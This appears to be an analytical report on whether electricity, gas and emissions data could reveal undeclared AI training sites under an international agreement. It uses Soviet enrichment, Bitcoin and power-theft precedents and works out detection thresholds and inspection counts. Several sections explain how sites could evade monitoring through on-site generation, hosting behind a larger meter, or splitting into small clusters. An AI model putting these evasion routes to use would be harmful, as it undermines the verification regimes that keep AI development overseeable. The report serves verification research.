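Yang and colleagues find that the one-sigma spread among the six inventories is within 5 percent for China's national total and between 10 and 50 percent for single provinces. In Shanghai, the spread is about ten times the national one. The inventories are annual, and most were compiled with far more time than a nowcast allows.

The inventories diverge because many of them start from a national total and divide it up using a map. ODIAC, for example, allocates emissions by the brightness of lights at night, except for those from large sources such as power stations. It gives the bright coastal province of Guangdong an average of 663 Mt a year, compared with 433 Mt in the other five inventories. Two of the six put Hebei, a centre of heavy industry, at about 416 Mt, while the other four average 618 Mt. Assigning emissions to the wrong province doesn't change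 the national total, so checking the total can't reveal the mistake.

Carbon Monitor's provincial figures show the same pattern. Huang and colleagues compared them with CEADs for 30 provinces over four years. Carbon Monitor's combined total was only 0.56 percent higher, but the typical difference for a single province in a single year was 9.4 percent, and one in five of these annual provincial figures differed by more than 20 percent. In every year, Carbon Monitor was 23 to 24 percent lower than CEADs for Inner Mongolia and 22 to 25 percent higher for Shandong. The gap for Inner Mongolia in 2019 was roughly 180 to 190 Mt.

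Daily provincial estimates are less certain still. Huang and colleagues estimate that the uncertainty of a province's daily total ranges from ±12.9 percent in Hainan to ±38.6 percent in Gansu. For daily power emissions, the uncertainty is ±23.8 percent in most provinces. It is ±73.3 percent in five provinces, including Beijing, for which the researchers had no local daily data and used the pattern of other provinces instead.

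The GRACED dataset spreads Carbon Monitor's national figures over a grid with cells as small as 0.1 degrees, about 11 km across at the equator. Its stated uncertainty for 2021 averages ±19.9 percent per cell at two sigma, compared with ±7.1 percent for EDGAR as a whole. If the GRACED figure is right, emissions from a town-sized area are known more precisely than those from many Chinese provinces, which is hard to believe.

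The researchers got the figure by combining Carbon Monitor's sector uncertainties, which they assumed to be the same in every country, with small additional uncertainties for the satellite data and the map. They estimated the uncertainty of the map, which comes from EDGAR, by simulating values from its own statistics, without using ground measurements. That procedure would not detect a power station that the map puts in the wrong cell. Yang and colleagues note that EDGAR locates power stations with a database last updated in November 2012, and that a more detailed Chinese database has about 1,300 more small plants. The error could be close to 100 percent in a cell with a missing plant.

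### Benchmarks that move

A nowcast scaled to official energy statistics changes whenever those statistics are revised, and China has revised its own often. *Assessment to China's Recent Emission Pattern Shifts* (Guan, 2021) lists three official revisions, in the yearbooks for 2005, 2009 and 2014. A fourth followed in the 2019 yearbook, when the government used an economic census to correct its figures for 2014 to 2017.

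A revision that changes every year by the same percentage does not affect growth rates, but one that covers only some years, like the fourth, can change the apparent trend. An analyst who judged a nowcast for 2016 against the original statistics might have reached a different verdict after the census.

Researchers also revise their methods. According to Yang and colleagues, the latest version of MEIC puts China's emissions for 2008–2017 an average of 1.43 billion tonnes a year lower than the previous version did. That difference is more than a tenth of the country's emissions, and far larger than any error found by comparing early estimates with later ones. EDGAR's totals for 2000–2012 hardly changed between versions.

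Much of the disagreement over Chinese emissions concerns coal. ODIAC's emission factor for raw coal is about 50 percent higher than the one in CEADs, whose researchers analysed 602 coal samples and data from more than 4,000 mines. Differences in how the inventories count coal can offset part of such a gap, so national totals differ by much less. CEADs' own two provincial series also disagree, by 1,168 Mt in 2021 for Shanxi, a major coal-mining province. Yang and colleagues recommend the series built up from separate sectors, which agrees with the national total and with other inventories.

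### Why agreement can mislead

Huang and colleagues caution that Carbon Monitor and CEADs may rely on the same official activity statistics, so the close match between them could be weaker evidence of accuracy than a match between separate measurements. They call their comparison a test of consistency. *Behind the Data* (2023), a report from the Chinese think tank iGDP, found that every database of China's carbon emissions it examined relies directly or indirectly on the country's official energy statistics.

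If those statistics missed 5 percent of the coal burned, every inventory that used them would miss it too, and the inventories could still agree to within 1 percent. Comparing the inventories shows how much the researchers' choices matter, such as which emission factor to use, but not whether the coal figures are right.

A separate analysis that seems to confirm an estimate can have the same weakness. Carbon Brief's *Record solar growth keeps China’s CO2 falling in first half of 2025* also found a decline that year. It used official data on fuel and cement production, customs records and commercial data on stocks, with emission factors from China's latest national inventory. Carbon Monitor's China series also relies on official production statistics and takes its benchmark from a national inventory, so the two findings are only partly independent. The problem is clearer with GRACED. Its researchers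 report that its distribution of emissions closely resembles EDGAR's, but they used EDGAR's map to make it, so a close resemblance is expected.

Evidence from outside official statistics is more informative. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which satellite observations matched China's provincial energy data better than its national data. They recommend more ground stations to measure carbon dioxide in the air, particularly in provinces where inventories disagree.

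### What size of change the methods can detect

The clearest success came in 2020, when Carbon Monitor's researchers estimated that world emissions in the first half of the year were 8.8 percent lower than in the same period of 2019, a fall of about 1.6 billion tonnes. They published this within months and also detected a recovery from late April as China's economy restarted. Jones and colleagues describe the work of another group, which used its own inventory of six sectors and found that daily emissions had fallen 17 percent below the 2019 average by April, with road transport contributing most.

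The estimate of an 8.8 percent fall is more reliable than the uncertainty of the total might suggest, because most of that uncertainty concerns the level of emissions and much of it cancels out when the same method and benchmark apply to both years. A benchmark that is too low, for instance, lowers both half-years by the same proportion and leaves the percentage fall unchanged. The proxies could still have misjudged the change itself, for example if a traffic curve came from an unrepresentative city. But such errors would have had to be large and point the same way in several sectors at once to erase the whole fall.

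The estimates are less reliable for changes below 1 percent. Huang and colleagues estimate that China's emissions fell by about 28 Mt, or 0.23 percent, in 2025, but the Global Carbon Budget and the Energy Institute both show a rise. The estimated fall is the difference between 230.7 Mt of reductions and 203.0 Mt of increases across provinces and sectors. It would disappear if Huang and colleagues had underestimated the increases by 14 percent.

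The estimated fall is small enough for the extra day in 2024 to account for it. China emits about 33 Mt on an average day, which is more than the estimated fall, so its emissions per day were practically the same in both years.

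## What national and regional electricity totals can show

Electricity is the best measured of everything an AI site consumes. The meters where regional grids exchange power can be accurate to 0.1 percent, according to Parshall. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) therefore proposes energy monitoring as a way to find undeclared data centres, and cites as a precedent economists' use of energy data to check economic figures. An accurate total will include the electricity of any hidden site that draws on the grid, but whether anyone would notice it depends on how large the site's use is compared with the total's normal variation.

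### How large one gigawatt is

A hidden site that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) is a test case that favours detection, because it would be about as large as the biggest AI data centres that companies build openly. It could run roughly half a million H100s. Running continuously for a year, it would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

The United States uses about 4,500 TWh a year, an average load of about 515 GW, so the site would add 0.2 percent. China uses about 10,000 TWh a year, an average load of 1,140 GW, so the site would add 0.09 percent there. Even a million smuggled H100s, the upper end of Scher and colleagues' estimate, would draw about 2 GW at full power, less than 0.2 percent of China's load.

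A one-gigawatt site makes up a larger share of demand on a regional grid than nationally. PJM, which runs the grid for thirteen eastern and midwestern states, expected demand to peak at about 156.4 gigawatts (GW) in the summer of 2026 (WDAD Radio, 2026). The site would equal 0.6 percent of that peak. Texas uses 475 terawatt-hours a year, according to *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026). The site would add 1.8 percent to the state's average load of 54 GW.

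### Forecast errors and weather

Grid operators forecast the next day's demand to decide which power stations to run. The errors in these forecasts are a good measure of noise, because they show how much demand varies for reasons even the operators did not foresee.

PJM's hourly forecasts for July 2026 were off by an average of 1.60 percent, and its forecasts for peak hours by 1.77 percent (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*). At the expected summer peak, 1.77 percent is about 2,800 MW, nearly three times the site's load. The hourly error was similar in other months, at 1.76 percent in February (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*) and 1.34 percent in May (Smith and Kimmel's June report).

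Forecast errors can be much larger on single days. PJM's benchmark for an acceptable error is 3 percent, and RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2025) reports that its demand forecast missed by more than that on five days in May 2025. PJM also overestimated demand during a winter storm in late January 2026, when RTO Insider describes its errors as relatively high.

Weather changes shift electricity demand by far more than the forecast error, because operators can predict most of them. In late October 2025, a cold front ended a warm spell in Texas, and the next day's peak demand was below 52,000 MW, down from 62,720 MW. That drop was more than ten times the load of a 1 GW site. Enverus, which sells competing forecasts, puts the grid operator's forecast error on the second day at 5.76 percent, or up to 3 GW.

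These errors give a rough threshold for detection. If they follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them lie within about 2.5 times the average error. With an average error of 1.6 percent, errors of up to 4 percent are normal, so a load that appears overnight has to be larger than that to stand out the next day. The table applies PJM's 1.6 percent to all four grids.

| Grid | Load | Share of a 1 GW site | Smallest sudden load that stands out |
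|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,140 GW (average) | 0.09% | 46 GW |
| United States | 515 GW (average) | 0.2% | 21 GW |
| PJM | 156 GW (summer peak) | 0.6% | 6 GW |
| Texas | 54 GW (average) | 1.8% | 2 GW |

The national thresholds are probably too high, because overestimates in some regions partly offset underestimates in others. But they would have to fall by a factor of about 20 in the United States, and nearly 50 in China, for a single 1 GW site to be detectable.

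A training site runs for weeks or months, so an analyst can average out some of the noise. If daily errors were independent, averaging over 30 days would reduce the error by a factor of about 5.5 (the square root of 30). The thresholds would drop to 0.4 GW in Texas, 1.1 GW in PJM, 4 GW in the United States and 8 GW in China.

These lower thresholds are optimistic. Errors on successive days often share a cause, such as a storm, and then they average out more slowly. Forecasters also retune their models to recent demand, so after a few weeks the site's consumption becomes part of the forecast. An analyst could avoid this by fitting a model only to data from before the suspected start date. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, publishes the errors of a related calculation called a backcast. It reruns the forecast with the actual weather, which removes the error caused by bad weather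 forecasts.

Growth in ordinary demand is harder to remove. China's electricity use has recently risen by 5 to 7 percent a year, which adds more than 1 GW of average load every week. An analyst who could predict a year's growth to within one percentage point could still be off by 11 GW. A regional grid operator might well notice an extra 1 GW that persisted for months, but couldn't tell from the total whether it came from AI chips, a new smelter or a group of ordinary factories.

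The smallest buildup that would stand out on a grid like PJM's or Texas's is around 1 GW, and only if the analyst has at least a month of data and can account for demand from other new customers. If the analyst can't account for that demand, the threshold rises to several gigawatts. In China's national total, the threshold is at least 10 GW, enough to power about five million H100s.

### The same site in emissions data

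A 1 GW site uses 24,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. At 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, that electricity causes 12,000 tonnes of emissions, or 0.04 percent of China's 33 million tonnes a day. Even if it all came from coal, at about 1 tonne per MWh, the share would be below 0.1 percent.

Ordinary events change emissions much more than one such site does. During India's June 2026 heat, power-sector emissions were about a million tonnes a day higher than a year earlier, which equals the emissions of more than 80 such sites.

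Provincial estimates are too uncertain to help. The smallest daily uncertainty for any Chinese province is ±12.9 percent. For an average province, which emits about 1.1 million tonnes a day, that would be about 140,000 tonnes, as much as 11 or 12 of these sites emit in a day.

Carbon Monitor derives its estimates of power-sector emissions from electricity data, so they add almost nothing for an analyst who already has such data.

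### What countries publish

The thresholds above assume hourly data, which few countries publish as openly as the United States. EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, collects hourly demand, forecast demand, generation and exchanges with neighbouring grids from 65 balancing authorities. These organisations keep supply and demand equal in their part of the country. They range from PJM, one of the largest, to some so small that an extra gigawatt would be obvious.

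The hourly figures combine homes, offices and factories. EIA publishes consumption by sector only monthly. It counts most data centres as commercial customers, who use roughly a third of the country's electricity, so a 1 GW site would account for about 0.6 percent of that sector's consumption. That is about three times its share of the national total, but the sector data provide only one value a month, compared with more than 700 hourly values.

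For other countries, the International Energy Agency (IEA) runs a tracker with hourly and daily data on demand, generation, trade and prices. It covers more than 60 countries, according to the IEA's *Real-time CO2 emissions from electricity documentation*. The agency's annual energy balances cover more than 150 countries, so the best comparable figure for many of them is annual. China's National Energy Administration reports consumption monthly, with separate figures for agriculture, industry, services and households.

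An annual total can be enough to reveal a large site in a country that uses little electricity. In a country that uses 100 TWh a year, about as much as Indiana, a 1 GW site would add 9 percent. China publishes monthly figures, but the same site would be harder to detect there because demand grows by several gigawatts a month.

All these data come from utilities and governments. Koopmanschap and Barten think the need for cooperation from these sources limits power monitoring in adversarial settings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also discusses obtaining grid data through espionage and measuring grid activity with separate devices.

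### Power that bypasses the grid

Electricity generated on site doesn't pass through the public grid's meters, so a facility that makes all its own power adds nothing to the totals discussed so far. AI companies now openly build their own on-site power stations, often because the grid cannot supply them soon enough. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to American data centres. It also estimates that on-site gas will supply about a quarter of the power at the sites where Anthropic has contracted for computing.

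On-site generation is a problem for grid monitoring even when nobody intends to hide anything, because a fall in grid demand may mean that a data centre has closed or that it has started its own turbines. Koopmanschap and Barten add that policies encouraging companies to bring their own power could make off-grid generation look normal.

A gas-fired site still needs fuel. Most of Anthropic's planned on-site capacity consists of simple turbines and engines, which are less efficient than modern gas power stations. At 35 percent efficiency, producing 1 GW of electricity takes about 250 terajoules of gas a day, or 6.5 million cubic metres. That is roughly 0.25 percent of American gas consumption, so the site would be about as hard to find in the national gas total as in the electricity total. Records for a single pipeline are more useful, because few customers on one line take that much gas.

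Burning that gas would release nearly 14,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day, based on the emission factor from the EU tracker. In the United States, turbines on this scale generally need an air-quality permit, and the applications are public. Official emissions databases are less reliable for finding them. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, its eGRID database covers virtually every grid-connected power plant with at least 1 MW of capacity, so a plant that supplies only its own data centre and has no grid connection can be missing.

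Permits and pipeline records are most useful for detecting a company's site when regulators want to know what the company is doing. A government that hides its own site can waive the permit and classify the records. It may not need gas either. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, which would be about enough for a site with 100,000 H100s but well short of 1 GW.

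Going off the grid costs money. Better Data Center Project cites a report that Anthropic committed $3.4 billion to generators with a capacity of 1.7 GW. That is $2 billion per gigawatt, not including fuel, construction or spare generators for use during repairs.

### Totals for data centres in plain sight

Hidden computing could be detected by comparing the data centre sector's total electricity consumption with the combined consumption of all known data centres. This requires good figures for the known ones, which can be very uncertain. In a Harvard-led study of 403 large American data centres, the estimate of their annual emissions fell from 52 Mt in the preprint to 25.7 Mt in the published paper.

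Guidi and colleagues started with a commercial list of 675 sites and used satellite images and building maps to confirm the floor area of 403. They knew the maximum power capacity of 397 of these and estimated the other six with a statistical model. They then calculated each site's emissions in two steps:

electricity = power capacity × 8,760 hours × average share of capacity in use

emissions = electricity × emissions per kilowatt-hour in the region

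The preprint inputs come from *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues). *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026) gives the published emissions, and *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026) gives the corresponding electricity estimate. The last value for emissions per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in the table is the published emissions total divided by that electricity estimate.

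| Version | Electricity | Emissions per kWh | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 93.7 TWh | 561 g | 52 Mt |
| Revised version, June 2026 | 81.8 TWh | 545 g | 44.6 Mt |
| Published paper, November 2026 | 82 TWh | 313 g | 25.7 Mt |

Most of the first reduction came from a change in the sites' assumed average use of capacity, which Guidi and colleagues lowered from 66.3 percent in the preprint to 58 percent in the June version. The higher figure describes servers, which earlier research had found to be fully busy about half the time and to draw a third of their maximum power when idle. A building's electrical capacity also includes a reserve for hot days and future expansion, so its average use is a smaller share of the maximum. The remaining 1.4 Mt of the reduction came from newer data on power stations.

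The second reduction is larger, and electricity use can't explain it, because that stayed the same. The likely cause is an emission factor that did not match the electricity it was applied to. The June version uses a "combustion" intensity of 536 grams per kWh for PJM, which normally means emissions from fuel-burning power stations divided by the electricity from those stations alone. Guidi and colleagues multiplied it by all the electricity that data centres used in PJM, although a third of the supply there was nuclear. This in effect assigned nuclear and renewable power the same emissions per kWh as the average fuel-burning power station.

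The fuel mix supports this explanation. In the June version, coal supplied 15.2 percent of the data centres' electricity and gas 38.2 percent. If coal emits about 1,000 grams per kWh and gas 400, the average over all electricity is 305 grams. At that rate, 81.8 TWh produces 25 Mt, within 3 percent of the published total. The higher factor is also inconsistent with EPA's *Summary Data* (2025), which gives rates for all generation of 269 to 413 grams per kWh in three regions that cover much of PJM's territory.

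Dominici doesn't explain the change in the account of the published paper, so the cause remains an inference. The correction reversed one of the study's main findings. The preprint reported that electricity for these data centres was 52 percent more carbon-intensive than the national average. The published total implies that it was about 10 percent less carbon-intensive than EPA's average of 348 grams.

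An older estimate may have the same fault. The 2024 preprint *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues) estimated that 2,132 American data centres produced 105 Mt of emissions, with a carbon intensity 48 percent above average. Better Data Center Project still used the 105 Mt figure as its baseline in November 2026.

For detection, the uncertainty in the electricity estimate matters more than the mistake about carbon. Guidi and colleagues give a range of 68 to 99 TWh, depending on how heavily the sites use their capacity. The difference is equal to a constant load of 3.5 GW. So even though the researchers knew the location and capacity of nearly every building, they could not have told whether the group's consumption included three more sites of 1 GW. Their sample also covers only an estimated 56 to 82 percent of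 the electricity that large data centres of this type use nationally.

Worldwide estimates also disagree. A United Nations report estimated that data centres emitted 189 Mt in 2025 from using 448 TWh of electricity, according to *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026). The insurer Allianz Trade estimated 286 Mt for the same year, 57 percent above the IEA's figure, according to GMA Network.

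### Uranium enrichment in the Urals

In the 1950s the Soviet Union enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The process needs so much power that American intelligence analysts were able to estimate a plant's output from its electricity use. To hide the industry, the Soviet government built its nuclear sites in closed cities that did not appear on maps, as *Cold War Atomic Intel* describes, and kept electricity data for the Urals secret.

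Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes two ways the CIA tried to estimate the nuclear sites' electricity use. Its economists estimated how much electricity the region generated, subtracted ordinary consumption, and attributed the rest to the sites. Charles Reeves, an engineer who had managed power flows for Boston's electricity company, tried to trace the lines and power stations that supplied each site. Managers doubted that either method would produce reliable figures.

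In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* of a control room in Sverdlovsk, with a diagram of the regional grid on the wall. Censors had covered the names and meters. Reeves recognised one hydroelectric station by the layout of its power lines, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal, and worked outwards from there. Over several months he compared the diagram with more than 100 references in Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons.

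Small published details could help show where a power line went. One book described a new line "to Sverdlovsk" and gave the length of the first section to enter service as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from the power station and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant's power supply was 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent, and that the plutonium reactor site at Kyshtym had 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent. A U-2 spy plane photographed the enrichment plant that July. A detailed study of these new pictures, without a meter reading, suggested that his estimate for the plant was about 10 percent too high.

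The plant was as large as the hypothetical AI site but was on a much smaller grid. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* later put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW, of which the plant's share was roughly 15 percent. The economists could have misjudged ordinary consumption by several hundred megawatts and still have seen that a large amount of power was unaccounted for. The same plant would be 0.6 percent of PJM's summer peak, and a 5 percent error in estimating that peak would be about 7,800 MW.

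Estimating consumption from a list of power stations adds another error, because some stations are always out of service. Unplanned outages in PJM averaged 12,023 MW over 13 months, according to PJM's *System Operations Report* (2026). Reeves also knew roughly where the nuclear sites were, so he had to measure three suspected loads rather than search the region for an unknown one.

Electricity use became an unreliable guide to Soviet uranium output in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began to replace gaseous diffusion with centrifuges, which need only a small fraction of the electricity for the same enrichment. From then on, anyone who assumed the old technology would have misjudged output even with a perfect estimate of power. AI hardware is also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year.

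### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining resembles AI computing more closely, since it also uses buildings full of specialised chips that run day and night. China was the centre of the industry until the authorities shut down mines nationwide in mid-2021.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance publishes an index of Bitcoin's electricity use and a map of where mining takes place. The index starts from the network's total computing speed, which anyone can estimate from public Bitcoin records. AI has no equivalent public record. The map uses the internet locations of miners in several large pools, which are groups that combine their computing and share the proceeds. These pools covered less than half of the network.

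On the Cambridge map of Bitcoin mining, China's share fell from almost half in the spring of 2021 to zero in July and August, then jumped to about 22 percent in September. Miners could hardly have rebuilt an industry of that size in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many had kept mining, disguised their locations after the ban and later become less careful. For two months, the best public estimate of the hidden industry's power use was probably zero when the true figure was in gigawatts.

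The index's current estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use in 2021 is about 89 TWh, so the hidden mines' 22 percent share would be an average load of roughly 2.2 GW. China's average load that year was about 950 GW. The mines therefore used around 0.2 percent of China's electricity, far below the detection threshold for the national total. The evidence for the mines came from internet connections.

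In 2023 the Cambridge researchers lowered their electricity index's estimate for 2021 from 104 to 89 TWh. The old method had given too much weight to older, less efficient machines, though the network's computing speed had not changed. The correction of 15 TWh equals a constant load of 1.7 GW over the year, more than three quarters of the estimated load of China's hidden mines.

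## Searching local grid and meter records for hidden loads

A load too small to notice in national totals can make up most of the load on a neighbourhood transformer, so a utility with local records has a better chance of finding a hidden site than an outsider with published totals. Utilities already search these records for stolen electricity, cannabis farms and unauthorised cryptocurrency mines. Parshall estimates how well a similar search would detect the largest cluster that could stay off the draft agreement's register, which would have 16 H100s and draw about 26 kW.

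### From the power station to the meter

High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity from power stations to substations, which lower the voltage and divide the power among more lines. The last substations supply feeders, the lines that run through towns. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, and a typical one carries about 6.5 MW at peak demand. Transformers on poles or concrete pads then lower the voltage again, and each customer's supply passes through a meter.

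The site's 26 kW is the same at every level, but the demand around it shrinks.

| Level | Typical load or capacity | Share of a 26 kW site |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 515 GW | 0.000005% |
| Transmission substation | Hundreds of MW | 0.01% |
| Distribution substation | 10–100 MW | 0.03–0.3% |
| Feeder | 6.5 MW | 0.4% |
| Transformer for businesses | Up to 3 MW | 1% or more |
| Transformer for a few homes | 25–50 kW | 50–100% |

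The last row shows why Parshall considers homes very unlikely locations. The chips would also probably need a second air conditioner that ran all year. Excluding homes leaves about 21 million commercial and industrial meters.

### Steady loads on their own meters

Load factor is average demand divided by peak demand over a period. An office that averages 30 kW and peaks at 60 kW has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical because most businesses close at night. AI chips run day and night, so a site that averages 26 kW might peak at 28 kW, for a load factor of 0.93. Utilities could calculate load factors for most businesses today, because about 85 percent of American commercial meters are smart meters, which can record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour.

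A federal survey from 2018 suggests that about 943,000 commercial buildings, 16 percent of the total, have an average load above 25 kW. Few of them are likely to have such steady demand. Among 796 measured buildings with average loads of at least 50 kW, Parshall found only six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a computer model of the national building stock, about eight out of 492,000 buildings had a load factor that high.

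Those shares differ by a factor of about 500, and neither source is ideal. The measured buildings are mostly universities and public buildings, with almost no factories, while the model overstates how uneven demand is. Both also describe buildings with at least twice the load of a 16-chip site. If the measured share held for all 943,000 buildings, about 7,000 with no hidden AI would look as steady as an AI site. Many of these might have ordinary servers, since 116,000 buildings in the survey reported a data centre room.

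### Energy balance

A thief's connection bypasses the meter, so load factor can't reveal it. Utilities look for it with an energy balance, which is the upstream reading minus the sum of the downstream readings.

Suppose the meter at the top of a branch line records an average of 1,000 kW for an hour, and the customers' meters add up to 934 kW, leaving a gap of 66 kW. If engineers expect wires and transformers to lose 4 percent, or 40 kW, as heat, the other 26 kW is unexplained, which is as much as one 16-chip site would draw.

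This depends on a good estimate of the losses. A British study cited by Parshall found that calculations from half-hourly readings underestimated losses on local networks by 9 to 24 percent, because averaging smooths out the peaks in demand, when losses are greatest. If the true loss in the example were 48 kW, only 18 kW would be unexplained. On a feeder carrying 6 MW, the same percentage error would be 48 kW, nearly twice the site's load.

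Looking for sudden changes avoids much of this problem, because a constant error in the estimated losses does not change when a site switches on. But it misses a site that was already running when monitoring began, at least until that site shuts down.

An energy balance can't find a customer who pays for the electricity, because both the upstream meter and the customer's own meter record that consumption, so it cancels out. Load factor can identify a site that pays through its own meter, while an energy balance can identify one that steals electricity. Neither method reveals a site that draws its power through a larger customer's meter.

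### Measurements at Caltech

Parshall tested how visible a 26 kW load would be using once-per-second readings from meters on the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) campus network. Two meters on either side of a transformer carrying about 1.2 MW agreed to within about 0.2 kW, roughly 25 times better than their rated accuracy, so the meters were precise enough to register a 26 kW step.

The main obstacle was other equipment on the same line. At a meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary loads caused a jump of at least 30 to 53 kW about once a day, depending on the averaging time. The load fluctuated less at night, when a 26 kW step was seven to eight times the typical fluctuation. Ordinary loads still caused jumps of 18 to 20 kW about once every five nights.

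Parshall removed some of this noise with an energy balance, subtracting the readings from individual buildings. A 26 kW step was then five to seven times the typical fluctuation, even during the day, but the largest daily jumps still reached 19 to 24 kW in readings averaged over one to two minutes. Parshall also had to count one solar and equipment panel at 58 percent of its reading to make the network balance, and could not explain why.

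In another test, Parshall took the logged power use of real training jobs, topped it up to a site's full load, and added it to the campus recordings. The table shows how often a program then detected the site switching on.

| Load at the meter | Switch-ons detected | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 MW (one building) | 98–100% | 0.5–2.5 |
| 1.2 MW (part of the campus) | 18–24% in March and summer, none in winter | 5–21 in March and summer |
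| 5.5 MW (main campus supply) | No more than without a site | Not meaningful |

The table uses the total load on a line's three wires, which includes the site's load however the site is connected. A load on just one wire was easier to detect.

The last row is the closest to an ordinary feeder. Parshall concludes that feeder-level data can almost always identify a site on its own meter, but these results suggest that a total measured at the top of the feeder would often not be enough to detect 16 chips. The utility would also need readings from further down. Parshall did not test an energy balance for a whole feeder, which could involve more than 1,000 customer meters with readings every 15 minutes or every hour and clocks slightly out of sync.

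False alarms would also have to be far rarer for a national search, because one a day on each of 200,000 feeders would add up to six million a month.

### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

If a site takes its power through a factory's or hospital's meter, the utility's records contain only the combined load. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice a site that accounts for less than a fifth of its host's load. A 16-chip site would then need a host that averages about 130 kW or more, and the United States has about 235,000 such hosts. A site with 2,048 chips would have fewer than 1,000 possible hosts and one with 20,000 would have about fifty, all in well-documented industries such as oil refining and steel.

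Inspectors could visit possible hosts at random. To expose a covert training run, they would need to find only one of its sites. Suppose the run uses S sites among N possible hosts, and inspectors visit k hosts without repeating any. The chance of missing a particular site is 1 − k/N, so the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − k/N) multiplied by itself S times. Setting this to 5 percent, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site, gives:

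k = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/S))

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 131 sites with 16 chips each to finish within two years:

k = 235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/131)) ≈ 5,300

That is about 2,650 inspections a year. Parshall chose two years because, under an agreement like the draft, a training run longer than that would fall behind one that started later with better chips and methods.

The table gives the number of inspections needed each year for three sizes of run. The last column applies if inspectors don't know how many chips each site has and must cover everything from 16 to 2,048. For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

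| Training run | Sites with 16 chips | Inspections if size is known | Inspections if size is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

Smaller runs are harder to find because they need fewer sites. One or two 16-chip sites would be enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft agreement's ban begins. For a run that size, the same formula gives roughly 90,000 to 110,000 inspections a year, at least three times OSHA's total.

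The figures in the table also assume that inspectors always recognise a site when they visit its host. If they recognised sites only half the time, they would need twice as many visits to detect a run spread over many sites.

Another assumption is that the utility's records reveal every site that accounts for at least a fifth of its host's load. Parshall tested a simple search on 804 real meters, flagging any whose monthly consumption rose by at least 20 percent and stayed up for six months. When Parshall added simulated sites, the search missed 17 to 26 percent of those where the host used one to five times as much power as the site. Inspectors would have to find the missed sites by random visits too, which nearly doubles the number of inspections required. With both corrections, detecting a run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over 16-chip sites would take about 10,000 inspections a year, and detecting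 one of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than 90,000.

Visits to innocent customers whom the search flags would come on top of the random inspections. The search flagged 17 of the 804 meters when no site was present, a false-alarm rate of about 2 percent. At that rate, it would produce about 26,000 false alarms among the 1.22 million American accounts that use at least as much electricity on average as a 16-chip site. Checking them would take almost as many visits as OSHA makes in a year. A stricter version, which also required load factor to rise, produced only four false alarms but missed 46 to 69 percent of the sites that the simple version had caught.

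Finding one of 131 sites would barely slow the training run unless it led inspectors to the others, so much of the value of random visits is in deterring cheating. Parshall reasons that a rational operator cheats when the chance of getting caught is lower than gain ÷ (gain + penalty). A 95 percent chance of getting caught would therefore deter only operators who value the gain at less than 19 times the penalty. An operator who expected a decisive advantage from the finished model might not be deterred.

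### Stolen power in British Columbia

The best precedent for this kind of search comes from British Columbia, Canada. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year from BC Hydro, the province's public electricity company. That was about 1.6 percent of the company's sales, equivalent to a constant load of 97 MW.

Police files suggest that for a typical grower who stole electricity, the lamps alone drew 20 to 32 kW on average, close to the load of a 16-chip AI site. From this, Parshall estimates that there were 3,000 to 4,800 such growers, or fewer than half as many if cooling and ventilation used a lot of power. BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year between 2006 and 2010, and Parshall thinks it caught perhaps a tenth of the thieves each year.

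The company then installed 1.93 million smart meters, according to BC Hydro's *Fact sheet*. It compared their readings with data from about 9,100 measurement points further up the grid, roughly six per feeder. These comparisons could narrow a theft down to an area, where crews then searched for wires that bypassed the meter, according to the Invermere Valley Echo. After completing the programme at the end of 2015, BC Hydro expected theft to fall to 175 GWh or less that fiscal year, a reduction of about 80 percent.

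Energy balancing can't explain most of the fall in theft, which began in 2012. BC Hydro started feeding data from its grid devices into the search only in October 2014, after it was already using smart meters and other analysis. The figures also come from BC Hydro itself. Adrian Dix, an opposition politician, accused the company of inventing the theft estimates to justify the cost of the meters. BC Hydro denied this and said that three independent methods had supported its 2006 estimate of 500 GWh.

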